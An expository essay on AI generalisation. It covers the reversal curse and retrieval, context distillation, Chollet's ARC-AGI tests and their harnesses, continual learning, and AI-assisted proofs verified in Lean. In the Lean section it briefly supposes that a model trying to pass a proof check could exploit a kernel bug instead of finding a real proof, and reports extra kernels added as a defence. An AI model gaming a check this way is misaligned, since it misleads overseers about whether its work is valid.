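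This retrieval was an oracle, meaning that the researchers made sure it found a relevant example every time. In the mazes where agents learned by imitation, it supplied only relevant routes that began near the agent's own starting point. The experiments show what a model can do with the right memory, but not how it would find that memory among millions. People often fail at this step. Many of Gick and Holyoak's participants did not think to use the fortress story until they got a hint, and the oracle in effect gave the network such a hint every time.

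The benefit of retrieval also depended on what the network had practised. In the training data for reversals, an eighth of the examples contained a fact and its reverse together. When the researchers left these out, the network with retrieval got only about 12 per cent of the missing reverses right. After a similar change to the codebook data, it got about 6 per cent right. Seeing a fact followed directly by its reverse probably trains a network to draw inferences from earlier text in its input, which it can then do with a retrieved example. Agents that learned from rewards likewise needed practice with several goals in the same maze, one after another.

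All these networks were small and learned from artificial data. Lampinen warns in *What cognitive science can learn from AI* that results from such toy problems can mislead, because more and richer experience can change how a system generalises. Lampinen also admits to too often designing tests alongside the method meant to pass them. But the contrast between facts in the prompt and facts in the weights also appeared in GPT-3 and Gemini, so it is not just a product of small networks.

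### Two kinds of memory

The idea of adding a memory comes from a theory called complementary learning systems, which James McClelland and colleagues set out in 1995. In this theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly records individual episodes, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly learns general patterns from many of them. If the neocortex learned every new fact immediately, it might overwrite older knowledge. The hippocampus therefore stores new memories and replays them so that the neocortex can absorb them gradually.

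Lampinen and colleagues also propose that a record of a whole episode can serve a purpose nobody foresaw, whereas gradual learning keeps mainly what past tasks required. Giallanza and colleagues' model of rule switching relied on stored episodes in a similar way. In animals, however, damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas impaired latent learning in some studies but not in others, so latent learning probably does not depend on episodic memory alone.

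Engineers already use a similar method, retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for relevant documents and adds them to a model's prompt. They usually do this to supply facts the model lacks. These experiments suggest that it can also help with facts the model has learned but can't use for the question at hand.

### Making the weights more flexible

The alternative is to train the weights to answer more kinds of question. In their work with Gemini, Lampinen and colleagues put documents in a model's prompt and asked it to write rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions. They then fine-tuned the model on both these and the originals. On the invented celebrities, this worked about as well as having the documents in the prompt, and on several other tests it worked better. The added text only spelled out what the documents already implied. The drawback is that somebody has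 to guess in advance which implications will matter.

Golovneva and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact. With the same amount of computing, these models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained only forwards.

Another method hides words in a sentence and trains the model to restore them, so it sometimes has to work out the beginning from the end. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (*The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, 2026) tried two versions of this on the invented celebrities. BERT, an older model that reads in both directions, got 86.4 per cent of the reversed questions right, and Gemma 3, which reads from left to right, got 45.0 per cent. Both scores fell to zero when training never hid the part of the fact that the reversed question asks for.

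They also looked for signs that the models had linked the two directions. In both models, the internal activity for a fact was very different from the activity for its reverse. In Gemma, a simple classifier could not tell whether a change in activity was from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. The models therefore seem to have stored two separate facts, although the test could have missed a more complicated link. If so, the models had learned to answer reversed questions without learning that the two statements mean the same thing.

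Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, improved a model's answers to reversed questions without ever showing it the reverse of a fact. They added seemingly uninformative sentences, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to the training data. A model with a billion weights then answered 50 per cent of reversed questions correctly, up from almost none.

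To see why this could work, suppose the model has learned that Alice's husband is Bob. It then gives the same name for "Alice's husband" and "Bob". The wife of Alice's husband is Alice, so a network that treats the two expressions alike will also answer that Bob's wife is Alice. Ma and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds this solution in a simplified one-layer network, because it favours simple weights. But they assume that the network already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", so it starts with part of the connection.

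The two studies are hard to reconcile. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that a model has to practise predicting Alice from Bob, but Ma and colleagues' model answered half the questions correctly without that practice. The studies used different models and data, so it is unclear which finding holds more widely.

### Facts from separate documents

Models sometimes use what they have learned in ways that training did not require. In an earlier experiment that Lampinen and colleagues discuss, one set of training documents stated that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, and another stated that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When researchers asked the model to respond as Latent's AI, it could answer in German, although no document had connected the company with the language. In other work, models that had learned a function's code could work out its results without seeing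 the code again.

Lampinen and colleagues reply that a chain of associations, from the company to Pangolin to German, may be enough to produce the answer. They also note that success rates in such studies are usually low. The explanation by association is plausible, but it makes their claim harder to test. Unless researchers measure the associations beforehand, they can attribute any success to association and any failure to a lack of latent learning.

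*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) uses "latent learning" in another sense. It reports that models improved at mathematics and at operating computer programs while training without rewards, and that once rewards began, they improved more than models that had received rewards throughout. This resembles the rats' head start, but the reported gain is in general skill, not in using a particular fact for a new purpose.

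### Moving a prompt into the weights

Much of the 2026 work on continual learning, which means adding knowledge to a model without damaging what it already has, tries to combine the two routes. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) starts from the problem that knowledge learned in context is lost when the prompt is removed. Context distillation makes that knowledge permanent. As *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) explains, the same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher answers questions with a document in its input, and training adjusts the student's weights until it gives similar answers without the document.

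Distillation can also cause less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), fine-tuning three models on new knowledge made them lose a significant part of their earlier abilities. Distillation gave a much better balance between learning and forgetting. *Cortex* (October 2026) describes a system that keeps questions from earlier updates and practises them during later ones. This resembles replay in McClelland's theory, except that the system stores questions rather than whole episodes.

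What the student learns depends on what the teacher is given. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), students reached 89 per cent accuracy on new material when the teacher had both an article and a worked answer, but 75 per cent when it had only the article. Like writing out implications in advance, distillation is limited because somebody has to choose the practice questions. A system that keeps the original documents doesn't need those questions in advance, but it must be able to find the right document when a question arrives.

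Putting knowledge in the prompt is not always better than training it into the weights. The work on on-policy distillation found that small models improved when a larger model's accumulated experience was trained into their weights, but got worse when such knowledge was put in their prompts instead.

### One model, two ways of generalising

Lampinen's original account can accommodate these failures, because a model that can't reverse a fact has failed to apply past experience to a new question. But the account is incomplete, because how a learner copes with something new depends on the form in which its experience is available, as well as on how the new case relates to the old ones. In both of Berglund and colleagues' tests, the fact, the question and the logical relation between them were the same, yet GPT-3 almost always failed when the fact was in its weights and almost always succeeded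 when the fact was in the prompt.

No single score can show how well a language model generalises. Suppose a company tests a model with its safety manual in the prompt and then, to save money, fine-tunes the model on the manual and leaves it out of the prompt. The earlier test results no longer apply. The fine-tuned model may correctly tell an employee what to do about a fault, because the manual lists each fault with its remedy, but fail when asked which faults call for a particular remedy. The company would need to test the fine-tuned model with both kinds of question.

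## Solving unseen puzzles in the ARC-AGI tests

In the earlier cases, a learner's flexibility depended heavily on what it had already practised. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to limit this advantage by using puzzles that require very little knowledge and that neither the solver nor its developers should have seen before. (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and AGI for artificial general intelligence, which Chollet and his colleagues define as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.) Between March and November 2026, the best score on the newest version rose from under 1 per cent to 100 per cent. It is less clear how much of this rise came from general flexibility rather than from practice with similar puzzles or better software around the models.

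### Intelligence as efficient learning

A person who plays chess well is probably intelligent, because they weren't born knowing chess and must have learned it with abilities that also work elsewhere. Chollet argues that we can't conclude the same about a chess program, because its developers can raise its skill as much as they like by giving it expert knowledge or unlimited practice, without making it any better at learning. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far the task required it to generalise.

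To turn this into a formula, he measures information by the length of computer programs. H(S) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces S, and H(S | F) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it can also read F. Let S be the shortest program that performs a task well enough in new situations. Let F be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice cases, and A the learning system before any practice. Then

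generalisation difficulty = H(S | F, A) / H(S)

priors = [H(S) − H(S | A)] / H(S)

experience = [information about S in step 1 of practice + … + in step n] / H(S)

Priors are the share of the solution that the system has from the start. The information in a practice step is the number of bits by which the new data shorten the description of the solution, given the information the system already has. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing from the original system and the best short program for the practice cases combined.

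The system's efficiency on one task, after one particular course of practice, is

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet multiplies this by the level of skill required and by the value we place on the task. He then averages over the possible courses of practice, counting those that don't lead to the required skill as zero, and then over all the tasks.

Suppose the shortest good program for a task has 1,000 bits, and a system starts with 400 of them, so its priors are 0.4. Practice supplies the other 600 bits, so its experience is 0.6. If the original system and the short program for the practice cases together lack 400 of the 1,000 bits, the generalisation difficulty is 0.4. Efficiency is the difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience, which is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6), or 0.4. A learner that has to see everything twice before taking it in has an experience of 1.2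 and an efficiency of 0.25.

The formula gives no credit for a task if the simplest program that fits the practice cases also works on the new ones, since the generalisation difficulty is then zero. Chollet illustrates this difficulty with points on a line. A learner is told that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". A very short rule, that positive numbers are true, fits both points but fails on the next one, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future means keeping information that was not useful in the past, which latent learning also requires.

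This conflicts less than it seems to with the view that networks generalise because they prefer simple solutions, since Solomonoff's idealised method also keeps all its past data and every program that fits them, not just the shortest one.

Nobody can calculate the formula for a real system, because no program can compute H in every case. Chollet offers it as a guide for test designers, who should state what knowledge a test assumes, choose tasks that AI developers don't know in advance, and ensure that unlimited practice can't produce a high score.

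### Coloured grids

Chollet's first attempt at such a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, appeared in 2019 with 1,000 puzzles, 200 of which he kept private. Each puzzle has about three examples, and each example is a pair of grids with up to 30 by 30 coloured squares. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then apply it to a new grid. The solver must produce the whole output grid, including its size, and gets no credit if any square is wrong. In one puzzle, the first grid in each of three examples contains an unfinished pattern, and the second shows the pattern completed so that it is symmetrical. The solver then has to complete another unfinished pattern in the same way.

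Solvers may rely on core knowledge, a small set of assumptions that people seem to be born with. One is that objects hold together, continue to exist when hidden, and affect each other by contact. Another is that some objects are agents that pursue goals. Core knowledge also includes small numbers with simple addition and subtraction, and basic geometry, such as distance and the difference between inside and outside. The puzzles avoid words, arrows, and anything else a person has to learn, such as what a cat looks like. Chollet admits that psychologists have not settled exactly what people know at birth.

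The first version is easy for people. Two people who tried its private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent, and together solved every one, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC-AGI-2, which followed in March 2025, uses the same kind of grid but often combines several rules. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for the first version.

### From program search to reasoning models

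The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winners of a 2020 competition with 913 teams solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles. They wrote a library of simple operations on grids, and their program tried combinations until one fitted the examples. Most of the knowledge came from the programmers. Variants of this approach dominated for the next three years.

In 2024, test-time training raised the best score in the competition to 53.5 per cent. This method fine-tunes a model on each puzzle's examples before it answers, so the model can learn the rule through changes to its weights as well as from its input.

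Language models that answered directly did badly on ARC-AGI-1 even as they grew larger, and this was still true as of March 2026. The breakthrough for general models came with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer. Models also did far better in the card-sorting experiments when they could reason first.

ARC-AGI-2 then followed a similar course in less than two years:

| Date | Solver | Score on ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
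|---|---|---|
| 2025 | NVARC, winner of the competition | 24.0 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4 |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, winner of the competition | 91.25 |

NVARC, a team from the chip company NVIDIA, combined test-time training with artificial practice puzzles, using a model with 4 billion weights. ARC Prize puts the cost at 20 US cents per puzzle. For 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85 per cent on the private puzzles, within strict limits on computing. ARC Prize announced on 4 December that four teams had passed the target. According to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, Yi-Chia Chen's system reached 91.25 per cent with open-source AI and no internet access.

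### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small computer games. Each screen has 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. A player can use at most five keys, undo a move or click on a square, and nothing happens between moves. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy enough to teach the basic idea, and later levels combine it with others.

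This makes the test closer to the everyday situations in Lampinen's account. In a grid puzzle, the solver receives all the evidence at once and knows that there is a rule to find. In these games, it has to decide which actions would be informative, work out the goal, and revise its ideas when something unexpected happens.

The designers tried to make every game different from existing video games and from the others in the test. They checked this by asking whether one program could solve two games in less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. They also required that, except on the easy first levels, random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones, so practice on the public set should be of limited help.

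The score depends on how many actions a player needs. As *VISTA* (2026) sets out the official rule, the score for a completed level is

min( 1.15, (h / a)² )

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is a human benchmark. Ten people try each game on first contact, and h is the number of actions used by the upper-median player among those who finished the level, for example the third-best of five. If that person needed 10 actions and the model needed 100, the model earns (10/100)², or 1 per cent. With 20 actions it would earn 25 per cent. Time spent reasoning between moves doesn't count.

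Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15, so a model that matches the human benchmark on the first three levels and then gets stuck earns 6/15, or 40 per cent. The total can't exceed 100 per cent, even if the model is faster than people.

A score of 1 per cent could therefore come from a model that finishes many levels very inefficiently or from one that finishes few levels at all, so it doesn't mean that the model solved one game in a hundred. In practice, inefficient models often score nothing on levels they could have finished, because the foundation stops expensive models after five times the human number of actions. The model that needs 100 actions instead of 10 would reach the limit after 50 and score nothing. The *ARC-AGI-3* report calls the effect on scores negligible, which is reasonable for totals, but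 the scores provide little information about slow learners.

The foundation's statement that people can solve all the games also needs qualifying, because the foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten testers completed every level, and the designers reworked games that people found too hard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. A perfect score therefore means matching fairly successful people on games chosen because people can solve them.

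### From half a per cent to 100

When the test appeared, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading models, 0.5 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.8 reached 1.5, as Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, recounts. Scores then rose quickly:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | not reported |
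| Claude Opus 5 | Summer | 30.2 | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By December | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By December | 81.2 | not reported |

The two columns of scores differ in what the model can remember between moves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100 per cent, but Fable 5.2 had the best score on the standard harness.

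The foundation's May analysis of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 shows what held these earlier models back. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the patterns the foundation found. Models sometimes mistook a new game for a familiar one, such as Breakout or Tetris, and then played by the wrong rules. This is negative transfer, as in the water-jar experiments. The models knew about games, but they trusted a superficial resemblance over evidence from the new game.

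By September, GPT-6 Astra handled the games very differently. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model wrote down a game's workings as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the situation and plan its moves. It used fewer actions than the median tester on 96 per cent of levels. A model that builds such a description can also check it against what happens next, which should make it easier to notice when it has mistaken a new game for a familiar one such as Tetris.

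Astra cost less to run when it reasoned for longer. On the standard harness, it scored 38.6 per cent at a medium reasoning setting for about $48,000, and 62.7 per cent at the highest setting for about $26,000. With more reasoning, it finished games in fewer moves, so the foundation ran the model fewer times.

Entrants in the open competition, who had to run their systems on limited hardware, did not quite catch up. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56 per cent, and Fields Model came second, 1.4 points behind. ARC Prize had described an earlier Tufa Labs entry as a small open model that plays by writing and running Python programs. The $700,000 grand prize for this part remains unclaimed.

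### How much memory should a model have?

The foundation wanted to test models without software built specially for the games, because people can play without any. To see how much such software, called a harness, could help, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games. It then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, which those researchers had not seen. With the Duke harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0 with or without the harness.

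The foundation takes this as clear evidence that success on the games a harness was built for doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. The example does not quite fit that conclusion, because TR87 isn't one of the three games the report lists as targets. It does show that the right strategy could help a model make progress in a game where it otherwise made none, so the model had no trouble reading the screen or entering its moves. It also shows that the same help can be useless in another game.

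In July, OpenAI raised a different complaint: the official harness discarded its models' private reasoning after each action. The model still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it grew beyond 175,000 characters.

OpenAI changed both settings. Its own harness kept the model's private reasoning and, when the record became too long, had the model summarise it instead of deleting the beginning. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that researchers should test its models with these settings because that is how people use them.

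The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the new score with Claude Opus 5's 30.2 per cent. The comparison is misleading because OpenAI used the easier public games, which the foundation excludes from its official results. In a response quoted in the article, Chollet welcomed OpenAI's findings and accepted that companies might use different settings, even though this makes comparisons less equal, as long as they report the settings and the cost.

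The foundation has since published two kinds of score, one using the standard harness and one using a provider adapter. On the standard harness, a model can carry forward any notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long records. For GPT-6 Astra, the adapter raised the score by 37 points and cut the cost from about $26,000 to $19,000.

These improvements differ from those of the Duke harness because a general memory comes with no information about the games and keeps only what the model worked out for itself. In Chollet's terms, a strategy written for particular games adds to a system's priors, so the programmer deserves the credit for it. Since people don't forget their plans after every move, the adapter seems the fairer comparison with them. The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies' models under equal conditions,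 although it also tests how well each model writes notes to itself.

GPT-6.2 Astra's score on an unfamiliar game falls from 100 to 70.3 per cent when the model loses part of its memory, so neither score alone is enough to decide whether to trust it as an agent. A business that runs the model in its own software needs to test it there, because a model that adapts well in one harness may not in another.

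### Does practice on similar puzzles count?

By Chollet's definition of intelligence, if two systems reach the same score but one has practised on a million similar puzzles, that one is less intelligent. The published scores don't account for such practice. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions taken after a game begins, and companies rarely reveal what they trained a model on.

Chollet's foundation believes that this kind of practice inflated scores on the first two versions. A company can have a model invent and solve new grid puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the successful reasoning. After enough rounds, a private puzzle may be new in detail but lie well within the training distribution, so keeping its answer secret does not prevent inflated scores.

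Google's Gemini 3 had almost certainly learned from ARC material. ARC files store colours as numbers, and while solving a puzzle the model labelled 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the colours ARC uses, but the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colour code. This evidence does not show whether Google trained the model on ARC puzzles deliberately, or how much of its score came from that training.

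Even a much smaller system can score well on ARC-AGI-1 with only a narrow skill at grid puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights that learned only from ARC data and would not be expected to follow an instruction or play a game. Training and testing took a little over four hours on a single graphics chip. The network solved about 76 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, but only about 17 per cent of the more complex ones in ARC-AGI-2.

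Some of these puzzles can be solved without a neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program that searches for short rules using built-in pattern detectors based on core knowledge. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. It needed no training data, but Case and Danger had supplied priors suited to the test.

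The equivalent question for ARC-AGI-3 is whether newer models have practised on many games of the same kind. Claude Opus 5 was developed after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its ARC-AGI-3 results with its results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a Witness game built from common elements before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used.

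Practice probably isn't the whole explanation. The private games share few of their workings with the public ones, and GPT-6.2 Astra finished all of the private games about as efficiently as successful human players, so it must have been able to work out new rules and goals during play. Training most likely taught it a general method for exploring small, turn-based games whose rules stay fixed. That is far broader than skill at a single Atari game. The method may also help with other kinds of problem, but the score alone can't establish that.

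Chollet himself wrote in 2019 that a test's designers should establish its validity by comparing success on it with success at real tasks. The foundation points out that scores on the first two versions rose just as reasoning models became useful for programming. This is only suggestive, because many other test scores rose at the same time. Solvers have also done better at some demanding intellectual work than at these games. OpenAI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on them, although it had solved an open problem in mathematics.

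People have also had relevant practice before they take the test. Most adults have played some kind of game and know that coloured blocks may be keys, walls or targets. Chollet wrote that he didn't expect training on ARC's practice puzzles to improve people's scores, but said someone would have to test this. Without such a test, we can't be sure that human scores reflect core knowledge alone.

A more basic disagreement is whether learning efficiency is the right thing to measure. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares Chollet's definition with others, including one based on performance across many tasks and one based on matching an educated adult's profile of mental abilities. These are different quantities, so a system can do well on one and badly on another. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim that AI had already reached general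 intelligence held only under the definition based on performance.

Efficient learning matters when work will change in ways nobody has prepared for, and this dispute about flexibility is about such situations. When the task is already known, such as translating a report from French, an employer has little reason to care how quickly the translator learned the language.

The foundation aims each new version of the tests at whatever people can still do better than AI. According to Faisal, it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Tests chosen this way are good at finding weaknesses, but low scores on a new version don't show that models are inflexible in general, because the designers looked for tasks that models would fail.

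### Learning that lasts beyond one puzzle

Each ARC puzzle is a separate episode, so the tests don't measure whether a model that solves a game will remember the solution later or has become better at other games. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) introduces a test that measures both.

One test uses 25 rules from ARC-AGI-1 and a program that generates new grids for each. A model works through 200 puzzles, in which rules recur after long gaps, always with a different grid. It can ask for up to eight examples per puzzle, and it loses one point for each example and each wrong answer. If it fails eight times, it loses the full 16 points for that puzzle. A model that remembers a rule can answer at once and lose no points.

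The researchers then stop all learning and give two final tests. One has new grids for the 25 known rules and measures what they call memorisation. The other has 100 unfamiliar rules and measures generalisation. To separate learning from the ability a model started with, they run the same system again but wipe its memory before every puzzle. They then calculate

saving = (cost with wiping − cost without wiping) / cost with wiping

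If a set of puzzles takes 800 points with the memory wiped and 600 with it kept, keeping the memory saves 25 per cent. The table lists the savings for two models, GLM-5.3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

| Model | What it kept | Known rules (%) | New rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | The examples it had paid for | 44 | −2 |
| GLM | A program for each rule | 81 | 5 |
| GLM | Its own notes | 12 | 0 |
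| GLM | Notes written with expert guidance | 74 | 7 |
| Qwen | The examples it had paid for | 37 | −1 |
| Qwen | A program for each rule | 65 | 3 |
| Qwen | Changes to its weights | 57 | 29 |

The models benefited less from writing their own notes in an agent harness without guidance than they would have from just storing the examples. GLM remembered known rules well when expert guidance told it to check and save a program for each one. But stored notes, examples and programs had no clear effect on new rules, as the measured effects were small and within the margin of error. This makes sense, because a program that completes a symmetrical pattern won't solve a puzzle with a different rule.

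Changing the weights was the only approach that helped with new rules. Between puzzles, the researchers trained Qwen to imitate what GLM would have done in the same situations. Qwen then saved 29 per cent on rules that neither training nor the earlier puzzles had covered, so it had become better at solving such puzzles in general.

The useful knowledge here was how to approach an unfamiliar puzzle, and notes about old puzzles contained little of it. The experiments about Plato and Aristotle seem to show the reverse, since models could use a fact more flexibly when it was in the prompt than when it was in their weights. But those experiments depended on a particular fact, which the model needed to have in the prompt.

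Qwen, however, learned from a stronger model that had expert guidance, not just from its own successes and mistakes. Training it by rewarding its own successes or by having it learn from its own answers failed. So the experiment shows that weights can store a skill that generalises, but not that an agent can acquire one from experience without a better teacher. The main results also come from two fairly small models on the easiest version of ARC, and may not hold for a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

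As in CoinRun, more varied practice helped. A single Qwen model improved more on new rules when it learned from two or four users at once, each with a different set of 25 rules, than when it learned from one user.

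## Proving new theorems while failing easier tasks

The theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 are the strongest evidence that deep learning has no general inability to deal with new situations. A model may have practised on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, but it can't have memorised the proof of a theorem that nobody had proved. However, a model that could prove new theorems also failed at puzzles that many people find easy, so even a remarkable success can be a poor guide to what else a model can do.

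### Covering a network with loops

In July 2026, the Ultra version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which several mathematicians had proposed independently in the 1970s. The conjecture concerns graphs, sets of points joined by lines called edges. A cycle is a loop of edges. A bridge is an edge whose removal would cut part of the graph off from the rest, so no cycle can include it. According to the conjecture, every graph without a bridge has a collection of cycles that covers each edge exactly twice.

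Each edge of a cube, for example, lies between two faces, so the outlines of the six faces together cover every edge twice. OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* notes that mathematicians already knew the same method works for any bridgeless graph that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. The difficulty was with bridgeless graphs that can't be drawn that way.

The people involved contributed a long prompt. OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* instructed the model to assume that a proof exists, to run up to 64 agents at once, and to work for at least eight hours before considering giving up. The model was not to tell most of the agents which approach looked best, so that they wouldn't all try the same idea. Other agents had to check each candidate proof for specific mistakes. The model finished in just under an hour.

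In The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom calls the AI's proof short and elementary, and thinks people could have found it in the 1980s. He traces its main ideas to a 1983 paper. Bloom suspects that a person would have tried the obvious version of the key step, seen it fail and moved on, while the AI kept trying small variations. A problem's reputation for difficulty can also discourage people from trying it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, expects language models to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

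### The Riemann hypothesis

Two of the year's later results were much harder to explain by patience alone. In September, OpenAI solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote the whole result in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude.

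Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, every other zero has a real part of ½. The positions of these zeros determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size.

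Alpöge chose the general approach. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how he built on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics that mirrors the whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and says he is not yet an expert in the parts it supplied.

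Earlier attempts by AI had made partial progress. Anthropic reported that Claude had tried to prove the full hypothesis some months before and failed, but had produced a new partial result about the zeta function. On 6 October, an OpenAI model proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* quotes the mathematician Jonathan Keating, who had not expected to see even that in his lifetime and found the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

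### What a computer check establishes

Alpöge published only 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary written proof. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof against the rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the kernel with a language model, which is statistical and can produce a plausible step that is wrong. The kernel applies its rules literally and rejects such a step.

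A valid proof can prove the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is at least 3. Someone who writes this for Lean's natural numbers and forgets the word "positive" gets a false statement, because these numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The problem also occurs in practice. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 theorems in October, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

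Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof a day after its release. By then, two independent tools had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

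One reason for using several checkers is that AI agents are good at finding bugs, including bugs in the kernel. A model trying to pass the check could exploit such a bug instead of finding a proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean therefore now comes with four additional kernels. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of them and a proof that its checking method is consistent if set theory is. A translation of this kernel into another programming language guards against errors in the software that runs it, since the same error is unlikely to occur in both languages.

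The check established that the theorem is true long before anyone understood why. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a 265-page guide to the argument, which was written with the help of three AI systems and still takes some central steps from the Lean code without proving them. By 25 November, a team that included Anthropic staff and Claude had shortened the code to about 76,000 lines, and this version also passed the checks.

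### How new is a new proof?

No training set contained these proofs, so the models could not have recited them. The proofs also meet Chollet's stricter standard of novelty to the developers as well as the system, because nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic knew the solutions in advance. These results refute the claim that networks can only repeat or slightly adapt what people have already worked out.

It is less clear whether the proofs were outside the training distribution, because there is no standard way to tell whether a single theorem belongs to it. Language models learn from a lot of mathematics, so each step of a new proof may be of a familiar kind even if nobody has combined the steps before. The cycle double cover proof seems to be like this. It resembles a new SCAN command made of known words, except that the model had to find the right combination among far more possibilities.

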